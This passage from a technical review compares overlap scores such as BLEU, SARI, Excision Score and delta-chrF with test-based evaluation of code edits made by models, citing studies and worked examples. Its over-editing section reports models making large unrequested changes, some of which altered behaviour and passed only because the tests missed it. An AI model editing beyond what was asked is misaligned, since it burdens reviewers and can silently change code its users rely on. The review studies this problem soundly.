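L is `return width height`. This example counts only single tokens to keep the arithmetic short. The candidate and the reference edit both added `*`, so F_add is 1. The candidate deleted `+`, as the reference edit did, so P_del is 1. But it kept `-` and `border`, which the reference edit deleted, so F_keep is 0 and the score is 2/3. Plain SARI would count `return`, `width` and `height` as correctly kept, which gives a precision of 3/5 with perfect recall, an F_keep of 0.75 and a total of 0.92.

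| Output | Score | F_add | F_keep | P_del | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | SARI | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Candidate | Excision Score | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Copy of the original | SARI | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Copy of the original | Excision Score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A copy deletes nothing, so its P_del is 0 ÷ 0, which the table counts as 0. Counting an empty group as 1 would give the copy back a third of the marks, but counting it as 0 gives a perfect edit a score below 1, because excision usually leaves no kept text to score. An implementation therefore has to treat one of these cases specially, and scores for very small edits depend on how it does so.

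Finding the exact LCS of three texts takes time proportional to the cube of their length, since the standard method fills a table with a cell for every combination of three positions. For texts of 1,000 tokens that is a billion cells. Gruzinov and colleagues use a shortcut:

L ≈ LCS(LCS(original, reference edit), LCS(original, candidate))

This needs three pairwise comparisons, or about three million cells, and the time grows with the square of the length. All three texts contain the result, but it may not be the longest sequence they share, because the first two comparisons can match different tokens. When it is not the longest, some unchanged text remains.

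The score has two versions. ES-Line deletes only whole lines that all three texts share, and ES-Token deletes individual shared tokens, which it gets from a parser. If one operator in a line is wrong, ES-Token leaves only that operator in the comparison, while ES-Line leaves the entire line, so unchanged text again raises the "keep" term. ES-Token matches the test results more closely on HumanEvalFix, where most bugs are this small, but ES-Line does very slightly better on the larger edits of CanItEdit. Gruzinov and colleagues examined individual cases and found that token-by-token alignment can pair stray tokens in ways that make no sense to a reader.

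The first three requirements separate the methods:

| Method | Rewards the same change | Penalizes a different change | Ignores unchanged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete shared text, then BLEU | not for deletions | partly, because of false n-grams | yes |
| DiffBLEU | yes, too much for deletions | partly, because insertions can match deletions | yes |
| SARI | yes | yes | no |
| Excision Score | yes | yes | yes, apart from rare chance matches |

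The other two hardly do. All four scores generally rise when the original is moved further away, because the two edits then share more changes. All four also partly meet the fifth requirement, since n-gram counts don't record where code appears in the file. Gruzinov and colleagues claim only partial success here for Excision Score, though it does match misplaced insertions, which were common in CanItEdit.

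A stricter score checks only whether the right changes are present. *Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026), a study of tools that revise code after review, counts an "Edit Match" when the candidate includes every addition and deletion in the reference edit, whatever else it changes. For matching candidates, a second figure measures over-editing by comparing the size of the edit with the developer's. But a correct fix that needs fewer changes than the developer made counts as a failure.

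### Delta-chrF in the Zed editor

Zed is a code editor with a small model, Zeta2, that predicts the user's next edit. In late 2025 its developers needed a way to compare versions of the model, and Syvokon, in *zeta2*, a change to the editor's source code, added a change-only form of chrF. It works without a diff or an LCS:

1. Count all runs of 1 to 6 characters in the original, the reference edit and the candidate.
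2. Subtract the original's counts from the reference edit's counts, and do the same for the candidate. Runs in unchanged text cancel out.
3. Turn each negative difference into a positive count of a special deletion item. If `foo` disappears once, "not-`foo`" counts once, so a deletion can only match another deletion.
4. Compare the two sets of differences by precision and recall, average over the six lengths and combine them as chrF does, on a scale of 0 to 100.

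An unchanged copy of the input has no differences, so it scores zero if the task required a change. Matching the reference's deletions still adds a lot to the score. In one of Syvokon's automated checks, the reference changes `let x = 42;` to `let x = 100;` and the candidate writes `99` instead. The expected score is between 40 and 60. In another, the task is to delete "two" from "one two three", and the candidate replaces "three" with "four". The expected score is between 20 and 40, because both edits remove a "t" and break up the runs of characters between "two" and "three".

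The first version weighted recall more heavily than precision, with the usual β of 2. The later code, in *metrics.rs*, sets β to 0.5. A candidate that makes half of the wanted change and nothing else now scores higher than one that makes all of it plus an equal amount of unwanted change. The new setting seems right for an editor that makes suggestions as people type, because they would have to notice and undo every unwanted change.

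Zed trains Zeta2 to imitate a larger "teacher" model, and delta-chrF measures how closely it does so. According to Zed's *how we developed zeta2*, switching the base model from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to Seed-Coder-8B raised the score from 78.36 to 80.61, and users accepted roughly 1% more suggestions. But when the developers read the lowest-scoring predictions, they found that most were reasonable and took a different approach from the teacher's. They now compare each prediction with three teacher answers. In the talk *How We Built Zeta2*, Kunkle (2026), who heads the project, warned that such offline scores "don't necessarily correlate" with what users want. Zed therefore also tests new models on a share of its users before switching over.

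### Whether the changed code is right

The grading function shows how far these scores get. The DiffBLEU column below uses diffs without context lines, and the delta-chrF column uses Syvokon's first version:

| Line in the candidate | What the function does | DiffBLEU | Delta-chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| `elif score > pass_mark:` (untouched) | fails students on the pass mark | 0 | 0 |
| `elif score < pass_mark:` | swaps passes and fails | 0.77 | 33 |
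| `elif not score < pass_mark:` | works correctly | 0.63 | 27 |
| `elif score >= pass_mark:` (reference edit) | works correctly | 1 | 100 |

Both scores rank the copy lowest, whereas BLEU scored it the same as the harmful edit and higher than the correct one. But both still rank the harmful edit above the correct one, as diff_F1 did. ES-Token gives the two edits the same score because each deletes `>`, as the reference edit does, and neither adds `>=`.

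Bairi and colleagues saw something similar in whole repositories. After one round of edits, two C# projects had DiffBLEU scores of 0.99 but produced 4 and 6 build errors. A Python project with a score of 0.86 passed its validity check, which combined a type checker with a comparison against the developers' edit. These are only a few projects with different checks, and a second round fixed both C# projects. Still, a few wrong tokens among thousands of changed lines are enough to break a build. Bairi and colleagues had also edited the repositories by hand beforehand to make the coding style uniform, because harmless style differences, such as the model always writing `this` before a class member, would otherwise have affected the scores.

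Because Excision Score tolerates harmless differences, it can also give a correct edit and an incorrect one the same score. Suppose the reference edit changes `return end` to `return end + start`, and the candidate is `return start + end`. The candidate is correct for numbers, and Excision Score gives it full credit for the individual added tokens but none for the added two-token sequence. If both edits use `-` instead of `+`, the candidate returns a number with the wrong sign but gets the same score.

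## The view that no comparison with a reference can replace running the code

Change-only scores remove the effect of unchanged text, but they still rank a harmful edit of `grade_shares` above a correct one. A second view of the disagreement is that no better formula will fix this, because a program's text is a poor guide to what it does. One wrong token can make a candidate fail even when it is almost identical to the reference edit. A candidate can also pass while sharing little with the reference edit, since many different texts produce the same behavior.

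### Two more candidates for the grading function

Suppose a model changes the faulty line to `elif score == pass_mark:`. Students who score exactly the pass mark failed before and now pass, so `grade_shares([50], 50, 70)` gives the right answer. But students who score between the pass mark and the top mark now fail, so `grade_shares([40, 60], 50, 70)` reports only fails. The edited code has one wrong token, in the same place as in the original. BLEU is again 0.974, chrF is 0.989, and CodeBLEU is 0.992 with equal weights or 0.997 with the recommended ones.

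Another model discards the old code and writes this:

```python
def grade_shares(scores, pass_mark, top_mark):
    levels = [2 if s >= top_mark else 1 if s >= pass_mark else 0
              for s in scores if 0 <= s <= 100]
    return tuple(round(levels.count(k) / max(len(levels), 1), 2) for k in range(3))
```

The rewrite gives each valid score a level (0 for a fail, 1 for a pass, 2 for a distinction) and returns the share of each level. It returns the same values as the reference edit for any list of ordinary numbers. Of its 69 tokens, 40 match the reference edit, as do 18 of its 68 pairs of consecutive tokens, 9 of its 67 triples and 7 of its 66 runs of four. Most of the longer matches come from the first line, which is the same in every version. The geometric mean of these fractions is 0.216. Because the rewrite is shorter than the reference edit, BLEU multiplies this mean by a brevity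 penalty of 0.638, which gives a score of 0.138.

If the rewrite had kept the bug, with `s > pass_mark` instead of `s >= pass_mark`, it would score 0.136. That completes the four combinations:

| | Passes the tests | Fails the tests |
|---|---|---|
| High overlap | `elif not score < pass_mark:` (BLEU 0.957) | `elif score == pass_mark:` (BLEU 0.974) |
| Low overlap | the rewrite (BLEU 0.138) | the rewrite with `s > pass_mark` (BLEU 0.136) |

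BLEU differs by about 0.8 between the rows and by at most 0.02 between the columns. Across these four candidates, its correlation with passing is −0.01. The example was built to fill every cell, so finding out how often real models' outputs fall in each one requires examining those outputs.

### Evidence from translated code

Much of the early evidence comes from programs that translate code from one programming language to another. Tran, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?*, had a developer rate translations from Java to C#. One translation split a call in two and didn't compile, but its BLEU score was 0.673. A correct translation scored only 0.4 because it used a counting loop where the reference looped over the elements directly. (Spacing caused part of that low score, since their BLEU treated a name with a bracket attached as one token and a name followed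 by a space and a bracket as two.)

They also shuffled phrases in one system's translations without changing the average BLEU score. The developer's average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.88 for the original translations and 0.62 for the shuffled ones. This shows that BLEU can miss serious damage, though no real system makes errors designed to keep the score constant.

Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages*, stated both sides of the argument and chose to evaluate translations by running them. Their model, TransCoder, translates functions between C++, Java and Python. For their test set, they took 852 functions with versions in all three languages from a site of programming exercises and wrote tests for them. They introduced "computational accuracy", the share of translations that return the same output as the reference for every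 test input. With one translation per function, this is the same as the pass rate.

| Translation | Identical to the reference | BLEU | Computational accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C++ | 24.7% | 97.0 | 80.9% |
| C++ to Java | 3.1% | 85.4 | 60.9% |
| C++ to Python | 6.7% | 70.1 | 44.5% |
| Java to Python | 3.7% | 68.1 | 35.0% |
| Python to C++ | 4.9% | 65.4 | 32.2% |
| Python to Java | 0.8% | 64.6 | 24.7% |

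About 19 in 20 correct translations from C++ to Java differed from the reference. From Java to C++, the average BLEU score was 97, yet almost a fifth of the translations were wrong. Lachaux and colleagues conclude that BLEU "does not correlate well" with computational accuracy. Their averages give that conclusion little support, because BLEU ranks the six directions in the same order as the tests do. The averages show more clearly that the size of a difference in BLEU is a poor guide to the size of the difference in accuracy. Across the last four directions, BLEU changes by less than 6 points, while accuracy nearly halves.

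*Leveraging Automated Unit Tests for Unsupervised Code Translation*, the 2021 follow-up by Rozière, Zhang and colleagues, shows that a small difference can make translated code fail. In one example, a Java function prints a number in base two by repeatedly halving it with `x /= 2`. TransCoder copied that statement into Python, where `/` keeps the fraction, so the function prints a long run of fractions instead of binary digits. The correct Python is `x //= 2`. In another example, a translation into Java fails to compile because it lacks one pair of parentheses that Python doesn't need.

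### The Codex comparison

Chen and colleagues applied the argument to code that a model writes from a description. They had the 12-billion-parameter version of their model Codex write many attempts at each HumanEval problem, at a temperature of 0.8, which makes the attempts fairly varied. They ran the tests, computed every attempt's BLEU score against the reference solution, and plotted the scores of correct and incorrect attempts separately for each problem.

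The BLEU scores of right and wrong programs overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. A program that fails a test is not equivalent to the reference solution, so none of the high-scoring wrong programs were actually correct.

Varying amounts of unchanged text can't explain why the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs overlap, because Codex had no original to copy from and all the attempts in a plot answer the same problem. The evidence is still thin, since Chen and colleagues show plots for only four randomly chosen problems and report neither a correlation nor how often an incorrect program outscores a correct one. The two groups could also have different average scores even though their distributions overlap. The finding means that one can't pick out the correct programs by their BLEU scores, but BLEU may still carry some information about correctness.

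Chen and colleagues add that developers themselves judge code by tests, and that a team usually won't merge new code until it passes them.

### Syntax trees, data flow and learned comparisons

CodeBLEU is a possible objection to this argument, because its syntax-tree and data-flow components ignore some differences in wording. Ren and colleagues found that its scores correlated with human ratings better than BLEU's did on all three of their tasks, but they didn't compare the scores with test results.

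For the grading function, CodeBLEU's syntax-tree and data-flow scores are both too high for the faulty edit and too low for the correct rewrite. The faulty edit, which uses `==`, gets full marks on both for the same reasons as the untouched original. The correct rewrite has no counters, no `elif` and only one `return`, so it lacks most of the reference edit's subtrees and data-flow links. Both scores still measure similarity to one particular program, though they compare its tree and data flow rather than its text. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2023) make the same objection in *CodeBERTScore*, that valid code may have a different tree and data flow from the reference.

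CodeBLEU's syntax-tree and data-flow scores usually stay high after small rewordings. *ReCode* (2022) changed the syntax and layout of Python programs in ways meant to preserve their meaning, and compared each result with its source. The syntax-tree score was above 0.9 for 77% of the changes, and the data-flow score was above 0.9 for 89%. Scores were lower when a change inserted code that never runs or turned a `for` loop into a `while` loop.

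Comparing more abstract representations of the code can agree better with human ratings. Tran and colleagues also compared translations with their references using program dependence graphs, which record which statements depend on which others. For one system, the correlation with the developer's ratings was 0.55 for edit distance on the text, 0.82 for syntax trees and 0.91 for dependence graphs. But they could build graphs for both the translation and its reference in only 239 of that system's 375 translations, and in 75 of 375 from another system, because broken code often has no graph. The high correlation therefore applies only to the better-formed translations, and the ratings came from one person.

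Scores that use a neural network have the same problem. CodeBERTScore (Zhou et al.) turns each token into a vector that depends on its context and matches the candidate's vectors with the reference's. It can correctly rank some programs that BLEU misjudges. In one example, the reference returns the position of an item in a list. BLEU ranks a function that only reports whether the item is there above a correct function with a different loop, while CodeBERTScore ranks the correct function higher. However, *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (Naik, 2024) examined such scores on the outputs of ten models and found a correlation of only 0.16 with passing tests, compared with 0.72 with editing effort. These scores therefore mostly measure how much editing it would take to turn a candidate into the reference. *CODE-DITING* (2025) criticizes reference-based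 scores in general for penalizing correct code that solves the problem differently from the reference.

In *Improving ChatGPT Prompt for Code Generation*, Liu, Bao and colleagues (2023) report similar CodeBLEU scores on two tasks where ChatGPT's code was judged correct at very different rates. ChatGPT scored 50.18 when writing Java from descriptions and 48.80 when translating C# into Java. Three of the researchers read 100 outputs from each task and voted on whether each did the same as its reference. They accepted 31 of the programs written from descriptions and 59 of the translations. The tasks differ in their references and in how vague the instructions are, so the result is a reason not to compare CodeBLEU scores across tasks. It doesn't show that CodeBLEU would misrank two models on the same task.

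Every formula is also subject to the limit mentioned earlier, that no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Take any program P and input x. Let A be a program that runs P on x and then returns 0, and let B be a program that returns 0 immediately. A and B behave alike exactly when P stops on x, so a procedure that could always decide whether two programs behave alike could also decide whether any program stops on any input, which Turing proved impossible.

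This result also limits tests, although it is sometimes taken as an argument for them. No finite set of tests can establish that two programs are equivalent. Tests still have an advantage over BLEU, because a candidate that fails a correct test is wrong, while no BLEU score short of an exact match shows whether a candidate is right or wrong.

### Correct repairs of very different sizes

The over-editing study by Zhu and colleagues shows how much two passing edits can differ. Its 400 tasks come from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python problems with solutions and tests. Each task has one or two injected bugs, such as a reversed comparison or a shifted list index, and undoing them is a known small repair. Half of the tasks can be fixed by changing one token. The functions average about 10 lines.

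Zhu and colleagues gave 20 models, five times each, a function that needed a correction to a single line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, which checked the input, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. Its repair and the single-line correction pass the same five tests. Among the models that passed on all five attempts, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60.

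To measure over-editing, they use the token edit distance d, divided by the length of the longer function body:

excess = d(candidate, original) − d(reference edit, original)

An excess of 0 means the model changed the code as much as the known repair did. The clumsy but correct `elif not score < pass_mark:` has an excess of about 0.01. Zhu and colleagues average the excess over passing repairs only, so returning broken code unchanged does not improve a model's average.

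They tested 50 settings, each a model with reasoning on or off. Each setting got two versions of the request, and the second added "but keep as much of the original code as possible".

| | Pass rate | Excess | Pass rate, asked to preserve | Excess, asked to preserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 0.823 | 0.299 | 0.833 | 0.159 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no reasoning | 0.918 | 0.070 | 0.932 | 0.056 |
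| Average of all 50 settings | 0.815 | 0.195 | 0.837 | 0.131 |

GPT-5.5's correct repairs contained over four times as much excess editing as Claude Opus 4.7's. The added clause reduced the average excess by a third and raised the pass rate by 2.3 percentage points, with gains in 40 of the 50 settings. Repairs also added 26.6% less branching and nesting. Much of the over-editing was therefore unnecessary for finding the bug and could be avoided by adding one clause.

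Harder bugs don't explain the excess either. Among the kinds of bug that Zhu and colleagues highlight, models repaired shifted slice boundaries (`x[a:b]`) most reliably, at 87.4%, yet those repairs had the largest excess, 0.353. Of 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks and 63% solved the task again with a different approach. About 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects but still passed because the tests didn't cover the difference.

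These results count against using overlap scores to tell whether a repair works. A function of average length with 60 added lines is mostly text that the reference edit lacks, so its BLEU score would be far below that of the unrepaired code. But a developer reviewing the repair may well think the low score is deserved. Zhu and colleagues showed three experienced programmers 100 pairs of passing repairs, without naming the models. Where a majority of the programmers agreed on a preference, they found the repair with the smaller excess easier to review in 94.8% of pairs and more faithful to the original in 96.9%.

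That agreement is very high, but every repair in the comparison had already passed its tests. Edit distance identified the repairs programmers preferred among those that worked, but the study didn't test whether it could distinguish working repairs from broken ones. A large excess isn't always a fault, either. In a separate check of 100 passing repairs with high excess, one reader found unnecessary edits in 79 and a valid alternative fix in 17, and the other 4 were unclear.

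CodeBLEU did worse at measuring the size of an edit, which Zhu and colleagues tested by comparing each repair with the buggy original rather than with the reference edit. In two cases they print, o4-mini fixed the bugs and renamed some nearby variables, while GPT-4.1 rewrote whole statements. GPT-4.1 changed more tokens, but its repair was the smaller edit according to CodeBLEU. This can happen because each renamed variable breaks several n-grams, while a rewritten statement can leave long runs of the surrounding text intact. Some repairs even scored as smaller edits than the reversal of the injected bug.

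Zhu and colleagues describe correctness and restraint as separate qualities, and for single repairs they clearly are. Across models, however, their results show that those that fixed the most bugs also tended to change the least. With the plain request, all ten settings with a pass rate of at least 0.87 have an excess below 0.12, and all seven with a pass rate under 0.75 have an excess above 0.26.

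### Several references and harmless differences

Defenders of reference-based scores can reply that one reference is too few. If a score compares the candidate with many correct programs and keeps the best result, a correct candidate is more likely to closely match one of them. A score can also allow for harmless differences, such as a function call replaced by the function's body.

Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *PROBE*, applied the first approach on a large scale. They tested six models on 1,651 programming-contest problems for which people had submitted many solutions. For each program that a model wrote, they computed CodeBLEU against between 3 and 250 correct solutions in the same language and kept the highest score. They report that the models' average scores broadly agreed with their test results, but warn that the score may penalize a correct program whose structure differs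 from all the references, and that it can't replace running the code. They considered scoring only the programs that failed, to avoid penalizing correct ones, but each model would then have been scored on a different set of problems. Identifying the failed programs also requires running the tests first.

A bug fix in a real project usually comes with only one solution, the developer's change, whereas contest sites collect hundreds of solutions to one problem. Gruzinov and colleagues point out that writing more solutions by hand soon becomes impractical. If a task is to add a function to a file, covering each place where the function could go takes roughly one reference per line, even if the function itself stays the same. They therefore reserve extra references for larger differences and want the score itself to allow for harmless ones.

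Even a simple rule about which differences are harmless can be wrong. Replacing `not a < b` with `a >= b` before the comparison would give the clumsy fix of the grading function full marks. The two expressions are equivalent for ordinary numbers, but with Python's special value "not a number", both `a < b` and `a >= b` are false. A student with that value as a score would pass under the clumsy fix and fail under the reference edit.

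Both remedies help with correct programs that look different from the reference, but not with wrong programs that look similar to it, because adding references cannot lower a program's best match score. The edit with `==` will keep a BLEU score of at least 0.974 no matter which references are added. If the correct two-statement rewrite of `grade_shares` becomes a second reference, its score rises from 0.138 to 1, but the score of the version that still contains the bug also rises, from 0.136 to 0.963.

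## The view that overlap is a usable stand-in when tests are missing

Overlap scores can be defended even if tests are better. Much real code has no tests, or no practical way to run them, and a rough score may then be better than none.

### Why people don't run the tests

Testing an edit requires a working copy of the project and a test suite. Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) say in *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes* that setting this up for industry repositories in general is either impossible or slow and laborious.

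Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, add that generated code can be expensive and unsafe to run. They first considered using functions from GitHub for their study, but many made little sense outside their projects, even to experts, and it was difficult to isolate tests for them. They used HumanEval instead, which comes with tests.

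Evtikhiev and Sokolov point out that somebody has to write new tasks and tests for every language and every kind of code. They also worry that small models pass too few tests for pass rates to separate them. And if two programs both fail, one may still be much closer to a solution. In their example, the task is to remove the `None` values from a dictionary `d`, and two models answer:

```python
print(dict((k,v) for k,v in d.items() if v)))
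list(d.values())
```

The first line has an extra bracket and would also drop values such as 0, but a programmer could repair it in seconds. The second line throws away the keys and keeps the `None` values. Both answers count equally as failures in a pass rate.

The worry about weak models applies less than it did in 2022, and the models in Zhu and colleagues' over-editing study usually wrote code that passed its tests. It still applies to small models and hard tasks, such as the vulnerability repairs, few of which compiled. The argument about partial credit suits code written from scratch better than edits, because an unchanged copy of the original can get most of the credit for an edit.

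### How rarely researchers test edits

In *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 104 papers from 2015 to 2025, including work on code revision, in which a model changes code to satisfy a reviewer. They found no code-revision benchmark that reported how often the revised code built or passed its tests.

The survey lists six datasets for generating revised code that predate the era of large language models. The papers behind five of them report exact match, and three report BLEU and an edit distance. One of the datasets draws its methods from 20,243 open-source projects. Testing edits to all those methods would require getting each project to build as it stood at the time of the review.

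Some of this data isn't runnable code. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* describes a 2019 study that introduced exact match to this task. The researchers kept only methods of up to 100 tokens and replaced all but the most common names and values with generic ones. A model trained on such data produces code that can't run in its project until someone puts the real names back.

A Meta system that fixes code in response to review comments comes closest to an exception. In production, it shows the code's author a fix only if the fix builds and passes its tests and an automatic style check, or if the reviewer approves it. But its offline evaluation relies on exact match and on how often the output can be applied as a patch.

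The survey left out work on program repair that had no connection to code review, so its finding doesn't cover benchmarks such as HumanEvalFix. Even so, tested benchmarks for general editing are scarce. In *Edit, But Verify*, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026) checked a catalog of 180 code benchmarks, plus one they found themselves, for those that cover more than bug fixing, have instructions written by people, and judge a single response by running tests. Only CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench qualified. Over 90% of the problems in the two are in Python, and none are in TypeScript, Java, C#, Go or Rust, so neither benchmark provides pass rates for edits in those languages.

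Khan and colleagues don't accept this as a reason to rely on overlap. They call overlap scores useful as a lightweight baseline but insufficient as the main measure, because a high score doesn't show that a revision works. They say the same of exact match, but that criticism applies only to average scores, since any single revision that exactly matches a working reference edit also works.

They want new benchmarks to build each revised project in an isolated container, run its existing tests and report the results, with text scores as a secondary measure. This is sound advice for anyone building a benchmark, but it doesn't help someone who has only old review data or who wants to score edits in a project that no longer builds.

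### Agreement with programmers' ratings

Without tests, one can still ask whether overlap scores agree with people who read the code. Evtikhiev and Sokolov published the most detailed study of this in 2022 and revised it in 2023. They compared BLEU, chrF, CodeBLEU and three other scores with programmers' ratings on two Python datasets:

- CoNaLa consists of questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, most with a one-line answer. Five models answered 472 questions each, and 16 programmers rated the answers (the paper's introduction says 12). Each answer got about 4.5 ratings on average.
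- HearthStone consists of descriptions of cards from a computer game, which a model turns into Python classes. Two models wrote 66 classes each, and four programmers rated all of them.

The ratings ran from 0 (irrelevant to the problem) to 4 (solves the problem). On CoNaLa, with the average ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the five models came out as follows:

| Model | Programmers' rating | BLEU | chrF | CodeBLEU |
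|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNaLa baseline | 8.7 | 12.4 | 17.5 | 31.0 |
| tranX | 26.7 | 28.6 | 28.3 | 33.0 |
| tranX with extra training data | 35.2 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 34.1 |
| The same, with reranked answers | 40.1 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 34.3 |
| Codex | 59.9 | 33.0 | 42.8 | 46.6 |

The programmers rated Codex almost 20 points above the next model, but their BLEU scores were level. CodeBLEU scores did not reliably distinguish the three versions of tranX. chrF ranked all five models in the same order as the programmers did.

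Five models give only ten pairs to compare, so Evtikhiev and Sokolov constructed more. They took a real model's answers and replaced between 1% and 30% of them, swapping the worst-rated for better answers from other models, or the best-rated for worse ones. This gave them 81 models for CoNaLa and 29 for HearthStone, including the real ones. For every pair, they used repeated resampling of the test set to check whether a score put one model ahead with 95% confidence, and did the same with the ratings. They then counted how often the two verdicts differed:

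| Pairs of models | BLEU | chrF | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNaLa, scores 2 to 5 points apart | 15.1% | 16.2% | 9.4% |
| CoNaLa, scores 5 to 10 points apart | 12.0% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| CoNaLa, all pairs | 18.0% | 8.5% | 16.5% |
| HearthStone, scores 2 to 4 points apart | 24.4% | 0% | 0% |
| HearthStone, all pairs | 45.1% | 28.3% | 62.5% |

(The rows for a given distance include only pairs that the score itself could separate. The "all pairs" rows also include those it called a tie, where most of the disagreements were.)

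These results give two rules of thumb. A difference of less than five points on CoNaLa, or less than two on HearthStone, is too small to show that programmers would prefer the higher-scoring model. Larger differences are not always enough either, since BLEU's result did not match the programmers' judgment for 12% of CoNaLa pairs five to ten points apart and 27% of HearthStone pairs more than four points apart. Evtikhiev and Sokolov recommend chrF as the standard score for generated code, although ROUGE-L did better on HearthStone.

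This supports using chrF as a stand-in for people's opinions of code that models wrote from scratch, which is different from predicting whether edited code passes its tests. An answer that "needs to be slightly changed" earned 3 points out of 4, though it would probably fail its tests. Evtikhiev and Sokolov also compared only averages over each model's answers, because earlier work they cite calls for at least 15 ratings per answer before drawing conclusions about individual answers. Their study therefore doesn't show whether chrF can be used to judge a single answer.

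Of the two datasets, HearthStone is closer to code editing, because nearly all its classes follow the same template and so share a lot of text. BLEU and CodeBLEU had their highest rates of disagreement there, which fits the view that unchanged text dominates the score. But the evidence is weak, because the 29 come from only two real models.

### Tests that miss errors or reject correct edits

Another defense of overlap is that tests are less reliable than they look. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur examined the tests in CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench. EDIT-Bench takes its 108 problems from real requests that nearly 500 developers made through a VS Code extension. Five programmers wrote its tests by hand.

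| | CanItEdit | EDIT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of tests per problem | 13 | 4 |
| Median share of the file's statements that the tests execute | 100% | 40% |

EDIT-Bench has no reference edits, so Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur measured the values in the second row on model-written solutions, for the 91 problems where they could get one that ran and passed. Fourteen of the benchmark's 108 problems have only one test.

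The edited lines matter more than the rest of the file, and EDIT-Bench's tests cover them better, executing a median of 85.7%. But the tests execute none of the edited lines in 11 problems and less than three quarters of them in 39. Most of those 39 have low coverage for a deliberate reason, such as checking the text of the code instead of running it, and Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur judged only four to be inadequate.

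They found a bigger problem, which is that 59% of the 39 suites would not detect a change outside the part of the code that the user asked to edit. In one task, the model has to add dropout layers to a neural network. The tests count the dropout layers, so a model still passes if it also changes the size of the network's filters. Over-editing like this can do harm without lowering the pass rate.

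EDIT-Bench also has tests that reject correct edits. All 40 models that its makers evaluated failed the same 15 problems, and Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur traced 11 of these failures to the benchmark. One test expects 1² + 1² + 1² + 2² to equal 5, when the sum is 7. Another test, for an error-logging problem, searches the code for the exact text `traceback.format_exc()`, so it fails a model that logged the same information in the way Python recommends. This test compares wording instead of behavior, which is the fault that critics find in overlap scores.

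More thorough tests can change results considerably. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur cite a 2023 study in which adding tests to HumanEval lowered the pass rates of several leading models by 19.3% to 28.9%. Some models also changed places in the ranking.

All this is a good reason to distrust small differences in pass rates on a benchmark with four tests per problem, but a much weaker reason to use overlap instead. CanItEdit has far more thorough tests than EDIT-Bench, so thin testing is avoidable. Overlap scores also need a reference edit, which EDIT-Bench doesn't supply, so they can't replace tests there. Where a reference edit exists, comparing texts can reveal unrequested changes that the tests miss. But a changed filter size would barely affect BLEU or chrF computed over a whole file, so a score that compares only the changes would suit this purpose better.

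### Useful code that fails its tests

Code that almost works still fails a perfect test suite. Dibia and colleagues asked whether programmers find such code useful. They recruited 49 programmers at a large technology company and kept the data from 46. Each saw a series of HumanEval problems, with the reference solution beside an answer from one of five CodeGen and Codex models. The programmers rated how useful the answer would be as a starting point, how much effort it would take to correct, and whether it did the same thing as the reference.

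The final data covered 290 answers. Programmers rated 75 of the 77 that passed their tests at least "somewhat useful", along with 90 (42%) of the 213 that failed. One of the failed answers was meant to count the even and odd digits of a number. It doesn't handle negative numbers, but taking the absolute value first fixes it.

Passing the tests correlated more strongly with usefulness (0.62) than edit similarity (0.48) or BLEU (0.36) did. Usefulness correlated more strongly with low effort (0.94) than with accuracy (0.87), which seems to favor a score based on the distance to a correct solution. But the test result also predicted the effort of correcting an answer better than edit similarity did, which surprised Dibia and colleagues.

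They then combined the two measures:

hybrid score = the smaller of 1 and (pass + edit similarity), where pass is 1 or 0

A hybrid metric scores an answer 1 if it passes the tests and otherwise uses its edit similarity to the reference. This metric had a correlation of 0.70 with usefulness, higher than either of its parts alone.

The hybrid needs the tests, so it cannot replace them. It would also work badly for edits. The unchanged `grade_shares` function has an edit similarity above 0.99, so it would score almost as high as a correct fix under the hybrid, although it saves the programmer no work. Replacing edit similarity with a change-only score would avoid this.

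Dibia and colleagues suggest edit similarity alone as a reasonable alternative when tests are impractical, but their data give this only modest support. Edit similarity had a correlation of 0.33 with passing the tests, and BLEU had one of 0.19. Their choice of problems probably lowered the figure for edit similarity. They wanted cases in which tests and edit similarity disagreed, so such cases made up two thirds of the sample, compared with 30% of HumanEval as a whole (judged by the largest model's answers). But the participants could see the reference solution, and the question about effort asked how hard it would be to reach a correct solution similar to the human one, both of which favor a measure of similarity.

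Dibia and colleagues also argue that a correct answer rarely looks very different from the reference, because programmers prefer conventional code and models learn from what programmers write. This may hold for short functions, but it fits poorly with the repairs Zhu and colleagues found that were correct but changed more code than necessary.

### Predicting the test results with a language model

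Overlap scores now have a rival that doesn't run code either. Yadavally and colleagues gave a language model a patch and the text of a test, and asked it to predict whether the test would pass. Their data came from SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from Python projects, each with a developer's fix and new tests. An AI agent called Factory Code Droid had written the patches. The method has three steps:

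1. Extend the patch to show the whole of every function it changes, because the usual three lines of context are often too few to follow what the code does.
2. Show the model, Claude 3 Opus, the extended patch and one new test, and ask for a prediction and a confidence between 0 and 100. Repeat for each test.
3. Predict that the patch succeeds if the model expects every test to pass.

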